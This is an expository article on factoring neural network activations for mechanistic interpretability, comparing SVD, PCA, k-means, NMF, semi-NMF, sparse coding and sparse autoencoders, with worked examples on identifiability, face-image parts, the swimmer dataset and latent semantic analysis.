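# Nonnegativity and sign constraints in decomposing neural network activations

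## How activations are factored and where a sign constraint can act

A neural network passes its input, such as an image or text, through a series of layers. Each layer consists of neurons, and each neuron computes one number per input, called its activation. Mechanistic interpretability studies what these numbers represent and how the network uses them. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that single neurons are poor units of study because many of them respond strongly to several unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore look for patterns across many neurons, often by writing a layer's activations as weighted sums of learned patterns.

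Some methods let the weights and patterns take either sign, while others require one or both to be nonnegative. If neither can be negative, patterns can't cancel each other in the sum, so a pattern with a large weight visibly affects the result. It is less clear whether the patterns found this way are easier to understand than those from other methods, or closer to what the network computes, because every method also makes assumptions unrelated to sign.

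### One product, many factorizations

Put the activations of a layer into a table with one row per input and one column per neuron. In an image network a row may stand for a patch of a picture, in a language model for a token (a word or a piece of one). This table is the activation matrix A, with n rows and d columns. A factorization approximates it by a product of two matrices:

A ≈ ZD

Each of the k rows of D is a direction, a pattern over the d neurons, and together the directions form the dictionary. Each row of Z is the code of one input, the k coefficients that give the amount of each direction in it. For a single input a, the approximation is a ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₖdₖ. Fel, Boutin and colleagues showed in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (2023) that several techniques for extracting concepts from image classifiers are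 this same approximation with different constraints on Z and D.

The constraints matter because a good fit does not settle Z and D. Take any invertible k × k matrix R. Then

ZD = (ZR⁻¹)(RD)

so the codes ZR⁻¹ and the directions RD give exactly the same approximation, with the same error on every neuron and every input. R can rotate the directions, stretch them, or mix them into sums and differences. With 100 directions it has 10,000 freely adjustable entries, and reconstruction error is blind to all of them.

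Every method therefore needs a further rule to choose one factorization. The factorization is identifiable if the data and the rule together determine it up to the order and scale of the directions. Any structure in it that comes from the rule rather than the data is an artifact.

Nonnegativity is one such rule, and it shrinks the set of admissible R, but not always enough to leave a single factorization. *The Why and How of Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (Gillis, 2014) gives a small matrix that has two different exact nonnegative factorizations. Written with inputs as rows, the matrix contains (0,1,1), (1,0,1), (1,1,0) and (1,1,1). One factorization has three directions that each activate a pair of neurons, so each of the first three inputs uses a single direction, and the last is the sum of half of each. The other has a separate direction for every neuron, so the codes are identical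 to the data. Labeling the directions would therefore give two different interpretations of the same four inputs. Nonnegativity alone picks out one factorization only when the data meet further conditions.

### The rule of each method

In the table below, ‖·‖² is the sum of squared entries, ‖Z‖₁ is the sum of absolute values, I is the identity matrix, and M is a matrix in which every row lists each neuron's average activation. The table extends the scheme of signs that *Convex and Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorizations* (Ding, Li and Jordan, 2008) gives for SVD, NMF and semi-NMF.

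| Method | Minimizes | Rule | Negative data? | Negative codes? | Negative entries in directions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVD | ‖A − ZD‖² | DDᵀ = I, ZᵀZ diagonal | yes | yes | yes |
| PCA | ‖(A − M) − ZD‖² | DDᵀ = I, ZᵀZ diagonal | yes | yes | yes |
| k-means | ‖A − ZD‖² | each row of Z has a single 1, otherwise 0 | yes | no | yes |
| NMF | ‖A − ZD‖² | Z ≥ 0, D ≥ 0 | no | no | no |
| Semi-NMF | ‖A − ZD‖² | Z ≥ 0 | yes | no | yes |
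| Signed sparse coding | ½‖A − ZD‖² + λ‖Z‖₁ | rows of D have length 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Nonnegative sparse coding | ½‖A − ZD‖² + λ‖Z‖₁ | Z ≥ 0, D ≥ 0, rows of D have length 1 | no | no | no |
| Sparse autoencoder (ReLU) | ‖A − ZD‖² + λ‖Z‖₁ | Z = ReLU(AW + b), rows of D have length 1 | yes | no | yes |

The singular value decomposition (SVD) makes the directions perpendicular and orders them by their singular values, which measure how much of the data each one carries. Principal component analysis (PCA) is the same operation after subtracting the mean. By the Eckart–Young theorem, no factorization with k directions has a smaller squared error than the SVD cut off after its k largest singular values. A sign constraint therefore cannot lower the error, but the increase can be modest. On the last layer of ResNet50, an image classifier, Fel and colleagues measured a relative error of 0.54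 for PCA, 0.57 for nonnegative matrix factorization (NMF) and 0.66 for k-means.

Even when directions must be perpendicular, their signs are arbitrary. Since (−z)(−d) = zd, an SVD routine may return either a direction or its mirror image. *Resolving the sign ambiguity in the singular value decomposition* (Bro, Acar and Kolda, 2008) warns that this ambiguity can change the conclusions people draw. Someone who inspects only the inputs with the largest positive codes will see one end of the direction or the other, depending on which sign the routine returned. Requiring nonnegative codes removes the ambiguity, because a flipped direction would need negative codes.

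In k-means, each direction is the center of a cluster, and the code indicates only which cluster the input belongs to. Ding and colleagues derived semi-NMF from k-means by letting the 0/1 entries of Z be any nonnegative numbers and leaving the directions free in sign. NMF also requires nonnegative directions, so it suits only nonnegative data. It is also harder to compute than the SVD, which has an efficient exact solution. NMF is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case in reasonable time. Gillis describes the usual workaround, which alternates between improving Z with D fixed and improving D with Z fixed. This procedure can stop short of the best solution, so two runs may give different results even on data for which the best solution is unique.

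Sparse coding instead aims to use few directions for each input. The weight λ sets how much reconstruction error the method accepts in exchange for smaller codes. Hoyer, in *Non-negative sparse coding*, points out that the penalty works only if the scale is fixed, because shrinking Z and enlarging D by the same factor lowers the penalty without changing their product. This is why the directions in the table have unit length. Hoyer's nonnegative version adds sign constraints to the penalty and reduces to NMF when λ = 0, as *Online Learning for Matrix Factorization and Sparse Coding* (2009) notes.

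A sparse autoencoder (SAE) uses a small trained network, the encoder, to compute each code from the activation in one step instead of searching for it. The code usually has several times as many entries as the layer has neurons, and each entry, together with its decoder direction, is called a latent. The standard encoder ends in ReLU, the function max(0, x), so its codes cannot be negative. Some encoders with other final functions also rule out negative codes, while others allow them. The standard SAE has the same sign constraints as semi-NMF but differs in its sparsity penalty, the size of its dictionary, and its use of an encoder, which may be too simple to find the best code.

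### Two parts and three inputs

A layer of three neurons can illustrate the rules. Its activations are built from two parts, p₁ = (1,1,0) and p₂ = (0,1,1), which share the middle neuron. Three inputs produce the activations p₁, p₂ and their sum (1,2,1).

The SVD without centering returns directions along (1,2,1) and (1,0,−1), with singular values 3 and 1. They are the sum and the difference of the parts. The reconstruction is perfect:

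- p₁ = ½(1,2,1) + ½(1,0,−1)
- p₂ = ½(1,2,1) − ½(1,0,−1)
- p₁ + p₂ = 1·(1,2,1) + 0·(1,0,−1)

p₁ leaves the third neuron at zero, and the SVD reproduces that zero by adding ½ with one direction and subtracting ½ with the other. A reader who took the codes literally would conclude that p₁ contains half of the combined pattern plus half of a contrast. PCA does worse here because both singular values equal 1 after the mean is subtracted, so any two perpendicular directions in the plane satisfy its rule equally well.

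NMF with two directions returns the parts p₁ and p₂, because no other pair fits the data exactly. The directions in an exact fit must lie in the plane of the data, where every point has the form ap₁ + bp₂ = (a, a + b, b). Such a point is nonnegative only if a and b are, so each direction must be a nonnegative mix of the parts. The only two such mixes that can rebuild both p₁ and p₂ without subtraction are the parts themselves. K-means with two clusters must merge two of the three inputs, which leaves a squared error of 1 whichever two it merges.

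The sign constraint does not account for the whole difference between SVD and NMF, because SVD also requires its directions to be orthogonal. The parts overlap in the middle neuron, so they are not perpendicular, and SVD could not have returned them whatever their signs. Signed sparse coding allows negative codes, yet its sparsity penalty is lower for the parts than for the SVD directions. With directions of length 1, the absolute codes of the three inputs add up to about 5.66 for the parts and 6.31 for the SVD directions. Isolating the effect of the sign constraint requires comparing two methods that differ only in that constraint.

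If a third direction were available, the sparsity penalty would favor placing it along p₁ + p₂, because the penalty for the third input would then be 2.45, compared with 2.83 as a sum of two parts. Hoyer ran a larger version of this experiment on 3 × 3 pixel images built from ten features, six single bars and four double bars. Nonnegative sparse coding with ten directions recovered all ten features. NMF found the six single bars when given six directions, but failed to recover even all of those when given ten. Two single bars make a double bar, so NMF reaches zero error with six directions, and nothing in its rule guides the other four. Nonnegativity alone therefore doesn't determine whether a double bar is one feature or two features together, whereas the sparsity penalty favors whichever representation has the lower total penalty.

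### Cones and subspaces

With signed codes, a dictionary can represent any point in the subspace its directions span. Nonnegative codes restrict it to a cone, the region of that subspace between the directions. In the example, the subspace is the plane of all points (a, a + b, b), and the cone is the wedge of that plane where a and b are both at least zero.

A subspace contains points that the layer could never produce. The plane includes (1,0,−1), which is impossible after ReLU, and Fel and colleagues criticize PCA because its reconstructions can contain negative activations where the network has none. A cone can leave out activations that are possible. With the three pair directions from Gillis's matrix, signed codes reconstruct the activation (1,0,0) exactly, using coefficients −½, ½ and ½. The closest reconstruction with nonnegative codes is (⅔,⅓,⅓), which has a squared error of ⅓.

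In NMF, the cone must contain the data and stay among the nonnegative points. Semi-NMF keeps only the first requirement. In the example, the directions (2,1,−1) and (−1,1,2) also rebuild all three inputs exactly with nonnegative codes. p₁ is two thirds of the first direction plus one third of the second, p₂ is the reverse, and the sum p₁ + p₂ takes one of each. Semi-NMF has no criterion for choosing p₁ and p₂ over this wider pair, or over countless wider ones.

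That freedom explains why semi-NMF can fit the data almost as well as the SVD. If the data, once projected onto the SVD's subspace, lie strictly on one side of a flat boundary through the origin, then k directions can form a cone that contains them all, and nonnegative codes match the SVD's error. Ding and colleagues worked through a toy matrix of seven inputs and five variables that meets this condition. With two directions, the residuals were 0.27940 for SVD and 0.27944 for semi-NMF, and they concluded that semi-NMF had improved interpretability without losing accuracy. The close residuals also suggest that the constraint does little to select the directions. Their comparison with the cluster centers supports this reading, since the semi-NMF directions lay at a distance of 0.53 from the centers. Convex-NMF, a variant that forces each direction to be a weighted average of actual inputs,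 came within 0.08 of them, but its residual rose to 0.30877.

In some cases the cone has no best width. *Exact and Heuristic Algorithms* (2014) proves that semi-NMF is NP-hard even with a single direction, and that it sometimes has no optimal solution. The inputs (1,0), (−1,0) and (0,1) are an example. The directions (1,ε) and (−1,ε) fit them more closely as ε shrinks toward zero, but the third input's codes, each 1/(2ε), grow without bound, and at ε = 0 the cone becomes a line that doesn't contain that input. In practice an algorithm stops at some positive ε, which depends on its starting point and on any extra penalty.

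### Which activations have a sign

NMF requires nonnegative input, so whether it applies depends on where in the network the activations come from. Activations after a ReLU are zero or positive, and so are their averages over an image. Many image classifiers have layers with such nonnegative activations.

Most activations in language models can be negative. These models are transformers, whose layers read from and add to a running total called the residual stream. The entries of the residual stream can be positive or negative. Each layer also contains an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which expands the residual stream into a wider set of neurons, applies a nonlinear function to each, and projects the result back. The original transformer used ReLU for this function. Many later models use GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU that dips to about −0.17 for moderately negative inputs. Gated MLPs such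 as SwiGLU, which Barez and colleagues cite as the design in Llama 3, multiply two quantities computed from the same input, and the product can be strongly positive or strongly negative.

Barez and colleagues conclude that classical NMF does not suit neural network activations, because they can be negative and preprocessing them to remove negative values may distort their structure. This objection does not apply to ReLU layers, whose outputs are never negative, but it is sound for other layers, as the usual repairs show. Adding a constant to every entry makes the data nonnegative, but it moves the origin, the tip of every cone, and so changes what counts as a sum of parts. Sign splitting gives each neuron two nonnegative columns, one for its positive part and one for its negative part. This keeps all the information but treats the neuron's positive and negative values as unrelated.

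A sign constraint on the directions D depends on the choice of coordinates, while one on the codes Z does not. In the hidden layer of an MLP, the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, so the neuron axes matter to the computation. The residual stream has no such special axes, since one could rotate them and adjust the neighboring weights to match without changing what the network computes. Such a rotation can turn a nonnegative direction into one with mixed signs, so requiring D ≥ 0 there would tie the directions to an arbitrary choice of axes. The constraint Z ≥ 0 is unaffected by rotation because it restricts only how the directions combine. Semi-NMF and standard SAEs require only Z ≥ 0, so they can be applied anywhere in the network.

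### Interpretable and faithful

A decomposition can succeed in two ways that need separate tests. One is that its features are interpretable, meaning that people, or a model acting as judge, can state what a feature means and use that statement to predict when it is active. To measure this, someone usually reads the inputs on which the feature's code is largest and writes a description, which a judge then uses to predict the codes on new inputs. The score is the agreement between the predicted and actual codes.

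A decomposition is faithful if it reconstructs what the network computes and if changing its features has the predicted effect. One common measure is the unexplained variance, ‖A − ZD‖² / ‖A − M‖². It weights all errors by their size, however little the rest of the network depends on them. Barez and colleagues therefore also give a measure based on behavior, the loss recovered. One runs the network with the reconstruction in place of the true activations and computes

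(L_reconstructed − L_ablated) / (L_original − L_ablated)

where L is the network's prediction error and "ablated" means that zeros, averages or noise replace the layer. If the loss is 3.0 in the intact model, 8.0 with the layer ablated and 3.5 with the reconstruction, the score is 0.9. Neither measure tests single features. For that, researchers change one code, let the network run on, and compare the output with what the supposed meaning of the feature predicts.

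In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) stress that these tests support claims of different strength, because a network need not use a feature even if it can be described very well in words. They also report that SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting values scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several standard evaluations, which is a reason to be wary of high scores in general.

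The three-neuron example shows that a decomposition can have one of the two properties without the other. The SVD and NMF both reconstruct the activations perfectly, so unexplained variance and loss recovered are the same for both. If a neuron in the next layer has weights (1,0,0), its input is the amount of p₁, which is simplest to describe using the parts because it depends on both SVD directions. If the weights are (1,0,−1) instead, the input is the difference between the amounts of the two parts. It then depends only on the SVD direction (1,0,−1), and moving the activations along (1,2,1) has no effect on the neuron. The activation matrix is the same in both cases, so which decomposition is closer to the network depends on the next layer's weights, which none of these methods takes into account.

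## Face images: when nonnegativity recovers parts

Environmental scientists had a physical reason to forbid negative numbers. To trace air pollution to its sources, they put the chemical elements in each air sample into a row of A and treat each direction as the composition of one source, such as a steel mill or motor traffic. Hopke spells out the reason in *A Guide to Positive Matrix Factorization*: no source contains a negative percentage of an element or emits a negative mass. PCA can return both. Paatero and Tapper therefore proposed, in *Positive matrix factorization* (1994), to minimize

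Σ (A − ZD)ᵢⱼ² / σᵢⱼ²

with Z ≥ 0 and D ≥ 0, where σᵢⱼ is the known uncertainty of each measurement. This is NMF with less weight on less reliable entries. They reported that it usually fit the data better than PCA followed by a rotation of its directions. The Eckart–Young theorem doesn't rule this out, because it covers only unweighted squared error.

Scientists already know that the sign constraint holds for the sources of air samples, but for faces it is a hypothesis about how images are built. The best-known test of this hypothesis is an experiment from 1999.

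### Three methods on one set of faces

In *Learning the parts of objects by non-negative matrix factorization* (1999), Lee and Seung factored 2,429 frontal photographs of faces, aligned by hand and reduced to 19 × 19 pixels. The matrix A therefore had 2,429 rows and 361 columns. They ran NMF, PCA and vector quantization (k-means) with 49 directions each. Each direction has one entry per pixel, so one can view it as an image.

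K-means produced 49 typical whole faces. PCA produced "eigenfaces", some of which looked like distorted faces, though many had no obvious visual meaning. NMF produced small patches showing several versions of mouths, noses and other facial parts, in different places or shapes. A large fraction of the entries were zero in both the directions and the codes, so each face used only some of the patches.

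Lee and Seung attributed the parts to the sign constraints, which allow patches to be added to form a face but never subtracted. Their k-means result shows that the constraints aren't enough on their own. Each k-means direction is an average of nonnegative images and its codes are 0 or 1, so k-means satisfied both sign constraints on these data and still returned whole faces. Getting parts also requires being able to add several directions together.

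PCA allows both signs and also requires orthogonality, so comparing it with nonnegative matrix factorization (NMF) doesn't isolate the effect of the sign rule. Independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for statistically independent components, also allows both signs but doesn't require orthogonality. According to Lee and Seung, ICA gives whole-face pictures when the codes are made independent. It gives more local pictures when the pictures themselves are made independent, but then every face uses all of them in combinations that cancel. Dropping orthogonality is evidently not enough to get both local pictures and sparse codes.

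The evidence that the patches are "parts" is visual. The experiment did not test whether written descriptions of the directions predicted the codes. According to Gillis, when sunglasses hide part of a new face, NMF can still approximate the visible parts well, and it handles such gaps better than PCA does.

### Updating by multiplication

Lee and Seung gave simple rules for computing NMF in *Algorithms for Non-negative Matrix Factorization* (2001). For squared error, one starts from random positive matrices and alternates between

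Z ← Z ∘ (ADᵀ) / (ZDDᵀ)

D ← D ∘ (ZᵀA) / (ZᵀZD)

where ∘ and / multiply and divide entry by entry. (The face experiment used a different error, derived from Poisson noise, but squared error gave similar pictures.) Everything on the right is nonnegative, so the new entries are too.

The gradient of ½‖A − ZD‖² with respect to Z is ZDDᵀ − ADᵀ. The fraction in the first rule exceeds 1 exactly where this gradient is negative, which is where raising the entry would lower the error. So the rule moves each entry in the direction that reduces the error. This alone doesn't rule out overshooting, and the proof that the entries don't overshoot uses a substitute function.

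Take one input a with current code z′, and let F(z) = ½‖a − zD‖². F is hard to minimize under the constraint because the matrix DDᵀ couples the codes to each other. Lee and Seung replace DDᵀ with a diagonal matrix K whose entries are (z′DDᵀ)ᵢ / z′ᵢ:

G(z) = F(z′) + (z − z′)·∇F(z′) + ½(z − z′)K(z − z′)ᵀ

K − DDᵀ has no negative eigenvalues, so G is never below F, and the two are equal at z′. The codes in G no longer interact, and minimizing it one code at a time yields exactly the multiplicative rule. Hence

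F(z_new) ≤ G(z_new) ≤ G(z′) = F(z′)

and the error never rises. The same argument with the roles exchanged covers D.

In the two-part example, the directions are fixed at p₁ = (1,1,0) and p₂ = (0,1,1), the input is p₁, and the code starts at (½,½). Applying the rule twice changes the code to (⅔,⅓) and then (0.8,0.25), and the squared error falls from 0.5 to 0.22 to 0.105. The second entry of the code keeps shrinking toward zero but never reaches it.

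An entry that starts at zero stays at zero, since multiplying it by any factor leaves it unchanged. If the input is p₂ and the starting code is (1,0), the update gives (½,0) and stops, with a squared error of 1.5, although the code (0,1) fits perfectly. Gillis notes that the rules can therefore stop where a small permitted change would still reduce the error. One remedy is to reset such entries to a small positive number. Gillis also found the rules slow on these face images, where a method that solves for one direction at a time reached lower error in the same time.

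### Why additive directions shrink

Suppose a direction covers a mouth plus a patch of cheek that is dark in some of the faces with that mouth. PCA can still use this direction and subtract the cheek with another one. NMF cannot subtract, so any brightness a direction adds stays in the reconstruction. If the factorization is exact, a direction with a positive entry at some pixel must have code zero in every image where that pixel is zero.

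In the small example, (1,2,1) is such an oversized direction for the input p₁. Its best coefficient is ½, which leaves ½ on the third neuron, where p₁ is 0. SVD corrects this by adding half of (1,0,−1), which NMF cannot do. NMF can lower the error only by narrowing the direction or using it less.

Gillis states this formally. At any solution, each entry of Z and D is either zero or the error has a zero derivative with respect to it. Where the derivative is positive, lowering the entry below zero would reduce the error further, but the constraint keeps it at zero. Many of the zeros in an NMF direction are therefore places where an unconstrained fit would have subtracted.

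The strength of this pressure depends on how many zeros or near-zeros the data contain. Lee and Seung scaled each photograph so that the mean and standard deviation of its pixels were both 0.25, then clipped the values to the range from 0 to 1. Any pixel more than one standard deviation darker than its image's average therefore became exactly zero. This preparation probably contributed to the result, along with the algorithm.

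### Faces that did not come apart

Lee and Seung did not claim that nonnegativity is sufficient to recover parts, and they expected trouble with objects seen from very different angles. Li, Hou and colleagues found trouble with faces too. In *Learning Spatially Localized, Parts-Based Representation* (2001), they ran NMF on a second collection, the ORL database, and got pictures of whole faces. They attributed this mainly to the faces being less closely aligned than in the first collection. This is plausible, because each direction is tied to fixed pixels and can't match a nose whose position changes between photographs. Their variant, local NMF, did produce local pictures from the ORL faces.

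Hoyer repeated both experiments in *Non-negative Matrix Factorization with Sparseness Constraints* (2004) and confirmed both outcomes. He then made sparseness an explicit setting. For a vector x with d entries, he defined

sparseness(x) = (√d − Σ|xᵢ| / √Σxᵢ²) / (√d − 1)

which is 0 when all entries are equal in size and 1 when only one is nonzero. The part p₁ scores 0.43 and the mixture (1,2,1) scores 0.14. The user picks a target for the directions, the codes or both. After each gradient step, the algorithm moves every constrained vector to the nearest nonnegative vector with that sparseness.

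On the ORL faces, raising the sparseness of the directions from 0.5 to 0.6 and then to 0.75 changed them from whole faces to local features. On Lee and Seung's faces, Hoyer got parts much like those of plain NMF when the sparseness of the directions was 0.8, and global pictures when it was 0.2. Setting the sparseness of the codes to 0.8 and leaving that of the directions unconstrained also gave global pictures, because each face then had to be built from very few directions.

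All these runs obeyed the same sign constraints, so the constraints alone do not determine whether the pictures are local. On Lee and Seung's faces, plain NMF reached a sparseness only slightly below 0.8 with no sparseness requirement, which is some evidence that those aligned images suit a description in parts. On the ORL faces, however, the user required most of each picture to be dark, so the locality is at least partly a result of that requirement.

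Hoyer found a similar dependence in patches of natural scenes. He used sign splitting to separate their contrast into a positive and a negative channel. Plain NMF returned round blobs from this data, but when he set the sparseness of the codes to 0.85, it returned oriented edges and lines, which resemble the features that early visual areas of the brain respond to.

An experiment on handwritten digits comes closer to changing only the sign rule. In *Deep Learning of Part-based Representation of Data Using Sparse Autoencoders* (2015), Hosseini-Asl, Zurada and Nasraoui trained two autoencoders with 196 latents, codes between 0 and 1, and the same sparsity penalty. The first had the usual penalty on all squared weights. The second penalized only negative weights, and it learned more localized features, mostly strokes and dots. Its reconstruction error was also lower, at 1.88 compared with 7.50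 for the first autoencoder and 2.81 for NMF. The lower error is weak evidence about the effect of signs, though, because the second autoencoder also had no penalty on its positive weights. The more localized features are better evidence, since there is no obvious reason why removing that penalty would make features smaller.

### The cone between the data and the walls

Donoho and Stodden asked in *When Does Non-Negative Matrix Factorization Give a Correct Decomposition into Parts?* (2003) what the data must be like for NMF to have only one solution. They framed the problem geometrically. All nonnegative points form the positive orthant, and each of its walls is the set of points where a particular neuron or pixel is zero. The data lie in this orthant, and the cone of an exact NMF, which has one edge per direction, must contain the data without extending past the walls.

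If there is room between the data and the walls of the nonnegative orthant, several cones fit, so a unique answer requires some of the data to touch the walls. Strictly positive data leave such room. The orthant itself is then one solution, with a separate direction for each pixel, but replacing each unit vector eⱼ by eⱼ + δ(1,…,1) for a small δ > 0 gives a slightly narrower cone that still encloses all the data. Semi-NMF has no walls, so a wider cone always fits, and uniqueness requires other kinds of conditions, such as those in *Convex Efficient Coding* (2026).

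They need not fill the orthant. Donoho and Stodden consider a round "ice-cream cone" around the diagonal,

{x : Σxᵢ ≥ √(d−1) ‖x‖}

which touches each wall along a single ray. The only cone with d edges that contains it and remains nonnegative is the orthant. Later work generalized this idea to fewer directions than neurons. As *Low-Rank Matrix Factorizations with Volume-based Constraints and Regularizations* (2024) explains, NMF is unique if k equals the rank of A and both factors are "sufficiently scattered". This means that the codes of the inputs, seen as points in k dimensions, generate a cone that contains the ice-cream cone there and does not fit inside any rotated copy of the orthant. The columns of D must do the same.

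For images, Donoho and Stodden gave conditions that are easier to picture. Each image is a nonnegative sum of parts, and each part can appear in several positions. Two further requirements carry the weight:

- Separability: every part in every position has at least one pixel that nothing else lights up.
- Complete sampling: the collection includes every combination of positions.

They proved that, under these conditions, NMF with one direction for each part in each position recovers the true parts. The exclusive pixels show which parts are present, and the complete sampling puts images on every wall of the cone.

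The theorem needs the added condition that the directions are linearly independent. For example, a figure with two limbs, each with two positions and one pixel per position, has four possible images, (1,0,1,0), (1,0,0,1), (0,1,1,0) and (0,1,0,1). Using one direction per limb position reproduces these images exactly, but so does using the four whole images as directions. The whole images satisfy both sign constraints but are linearly dependent, because the first and last have the same sum as the middle two.

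In text, where the exclusive feature is a word, it is called an "anchor word". Separability can also be defined for inputs, so that every direction has an input that contains it alone. NMF becomes easy with these pure inputs. Once the rows of A sum to 1, every input is a weighted average of the pure ones, so the pure inputs are the corners of the data. The longest row must be a corner. Gillis describes an algorithm that picks this row, removes its direction from all the other rows, and repeats until it has k corners.

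Real faces don't fit either version well. Gillis points out that assuming pure inputs makes no sense for faces, since no photograph shows only a nose. Parts are also unlikely to have exclusive pixels when the dictionary contains several overlapping versions of the same nose. And 2,429 photographs cannot cover all combinations of 49 patches. The theorem shows that NMF can find true parts, but not that it did so in the 1999 experiment.

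### The swimmer's torso

Donoho and Stodden checked the theorem on stick figures of a swimmer, each with a torso of 12 pixels and four limbs of 6 pixels each. Each limb takes one of four positions, which gives 4⁴ = 256 images of 32 × 32 pixels. They ran Lee and Seung's code with 16 directions, one for each position of each limb. It recovered all 16, but faint copies of the torso appeared in several of them.

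The torso breaks the conditions because it is in every image. Each swimmer has exactly four limbs, so every limb direction can include a quarter of the torso, or the four positions of the left arm can each include all of it. Any split among the four limbs works if the shares add up to 1 and all positions of a limb carry the same share. The error is zero in every case, so the split the algorithm finds depends on its starting point. A seventeenth direction could hold the torso separately, but separating it would not lower the error.

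Something similar happens with real measurements. Hopke describes an analysis of Hong Kong air in which sulphate turned up in almost every source. The analysts knew enough chemistry to consider this implausible, so they forced the sulphate down. Someone who factors the activations of an unfamiliar layer usually has no comparable knowledge of what its directions should contain.

### Adding a constant

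The layer with parts p₁ = (1,1,0) and p₂ = (0,1,1) meets the conditions in both forms. The first neuron is active only when p₁ is present, the third only when p₂ is present, and the inputs include each part alone. The data therefore span a wedge in their plane whose edges lie where the first or the third neuron is zero, so no other pair of nonnegative directions can produce the data with nonnegative coefficients.

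Paatero, Hopke and colleagues explain uniqueness algebraically in *Understanding and controlling rotations in factor analytic models* (2002). They break any change of directions into elementary steps, each of which adds or subtracts a multiple of one direction from another and adjusts the codes to compensate. Subtracting r·p₂ from p₁ gives (1, 1 − r, −r), which has a negative entry for any r > 0 because p₁ is zero on the third neuron. Adding r·p₂ instead keeps the directions nonnegative, but the input p₁ then needs a code of −r on p₂ to cancel the addition. Zeros in the directions can therefore block subtraction, and zeros in the codes can block addition. If neither matrix has zeros, as many kinds of elementary step are possible as in PCA, but each is limited in size.

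Now add 1 to every neuron, as one might to make signed activations acceptable to NMF. The three inputs become (2,2,1), (1,2,2) and (2,3,2). They no longer lie in a plane, so an exact fit needs three directions, and at least these sets provide one:

| Directions | What a reader would conclude |
|---|---|
| (1,1,0), (0,1,1), (1,1,1) | two parts and a constant |
| (1,0,0), (0,1,0), (0,0,1) | three unrelated neurons |
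| (3,1,1), (1,3,1), (1,1,3) | three broad patterns, each centered on one neuron |

With the last set, the first input is half of (3,1,1) plus half of (1,3,1), and the reconstruction error does not penalize this mixture. The constant acts like the torso, and it also moves the data away from the walls of the nonnegative orthant. *Sparse and Unique Nonnegative Matrix Factorization Through Data Preprocessing* (2012) instead transforms nonnegative data to contain more zeros before factoring, which brings the data closer to the walls and leaves fewer solutions.

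Unique solutions seem uncommon in practice. Hopke writes that enough zeros in both factors would make the solution unique, but that this is rare.

### Starting points and the number of directions

NMF is NP-hard. The exact method that Gillis cites runs in polynomial time only when the number of directions, k, is fixed, and the exponent is k². The face experiment used 49 directions, which gives an exponent of 2,401, so in practice people use iterative methods, whose results can depend on the random start.

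*An optimal pairwise merge algorithm improves the quality and consistency* (2024) reports results from 200 random starts on each data set. On some data sets, the results clustered at several distinct error levels, each corresponding to a local optimum that small steps can't leave. The paper proposes adding about 20 percent more directions, merging pairs until the original number is left, and continuing the optimization from there. This often escaped a poor solution and only rarely led to a worse one.

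It is sensible to repeat the run and keep the solution with the lowest error, and Hopke recommends about five runs. But comparing errors will not reveal the torso problem, where solutions with different directions have the same error. Detecting it requires comparing the directions, and even their agreement can be misleading. The program that Paatero and colleagues describe uses penalties that keep entries away from zero, which pulls its solutions toward the middle of the permitted range. Its runs may therefore agree even when equally good solutions lie on either side.

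The number of directions, k, matters more in NMF than in SVD. Increasing k leaves the existing SVD directions unchanged, but it may replace all the NMF directions. For the inputs p₁, p₂ and p₁ + p₂, both methods return (1,2,1) when k = 1. When k = 2, SVD keeps (1,2,1) and adds (1,0,−1), while NMF returns p₁ and p₂ instead. A label for an NMF direction therefore holds only for the k used to compute it.

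No general rule gives the right number of directions, k. Hopke reports from experience that repeated runs agree best when k is suitable, and more often produce several solutions when it is too high or too low. *Rank Suggestion in Non-negative Matrix Factorization* (2024) uses a related idea, measuring at each k how strongly the remaining error depends on the start. It reuses the random start for k directions as part of the start for k + 1, which keeps chance differences from obscuring the comparison.

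Another common approach is to choose k by where the singular values of A drop off, which can give too small a number. The rank of a matrix is the number of directions an exact fit needs when signs are free, and its nonnegative rank is the number needed when codes and directions must both be nonnegative. The two are equal when the rank is at most 2, but beyond that the nonnegative rank can be larger. The four images of the two-limbed figure have rank 3 and nonnegative rank 4. The swimmer images have rank 13 and nonnegative rank 16. Each limb is always in exactly one position, so its four position indicators add up to 1. Because this total is the same for every limb, SVD needs three fewer directions. Choosing k from the singular values would therefore give NMF 13 directions for 16 limb positions.

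## Word counts: topic models against latent semantic analysis

Word counts suit nonnegative factorization better than pixels do. A count can't be negative, and most counts are exactly zero without clipping, since a document uses only a small part of the vocabulary. Researchers have also used human subjects to test whether the directions found in text make sense, whereas Lee and Seung judged their face patches by eye.

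In the table A, each row is now a document, each column is a word, and each entry is the number of times the word occurs in the document. The table does not record word order.

### Latent semantic analysis and its negative weights

Latent semantic analysis (LSA) applies a truncated SVD to this table, usually after reweighting the counts and without subtracting the mean. Its purpose is to match documents that use different words for the same thing. In the earlier three-column example, the columns are "car", "engine" and "automobile", and the documents are (1,1,0), (0,1,1) and (1,2,1). The SVD returns (1,2,1) and (1,0,−1). LSA with one component keeps (1,2,1) and drops (1,0,−1), which records only which synonym a document used. A new document containing only "car" and another containing only "automobile" share no words, but both get the code 0.41 on the kept component (scaled to length 1),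 so LSA treats them as the same.

If the columns are renamed "metal", "lead" and "law" and the numbers stay the same, (1,0,−1) separates documents about metals from documents about rules, so it is worth keeping. Its weight of −1 on "law" means that documents with a positive code on this component contain "law" less often than (1,2,1) alone would predict. The weight can't be a count or a probability, and it doesn't make "law" the opposite of "metal" in meaning. A code of zero on a contrast like this is ambiguous, because a document gets zero if it has equal amounts of "metal" and "law" or if it has neither.

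Almost every component of LSA has to be a contrast. In a table without negative entries, the first SVD direction can always be chosen without negative entries too, by the Perron–Frobenius theorem. It roughly follows the overall frequency of the words, and its codes tend to follow the length of the documents. If all its entries are positive, any other direction d₂ must have entries of both signs, because orthogonality requires

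Σⱼ d₁ⱼd₂ⱼ = 0

The first direction can contain zeros if the documents fall into groups that share no words with each other. Otherwise, the frequency component and the contrasts appear whatever the documents are about, so they are artifacts of the method.

Arora, Ge and Moitra (2012) describe the same limit in *Learning Topic Models*. When documents mix several topics, earlier SVD-based methods with guarantees recover only the span of the topics (the subspace they lie in), not the individual topics. The subspace is enough to measure how similar two documents are, since similarity depends on the reconstruction ZD and not on how it is divided into Z and D, but interpreting the topics requires their individual directions.

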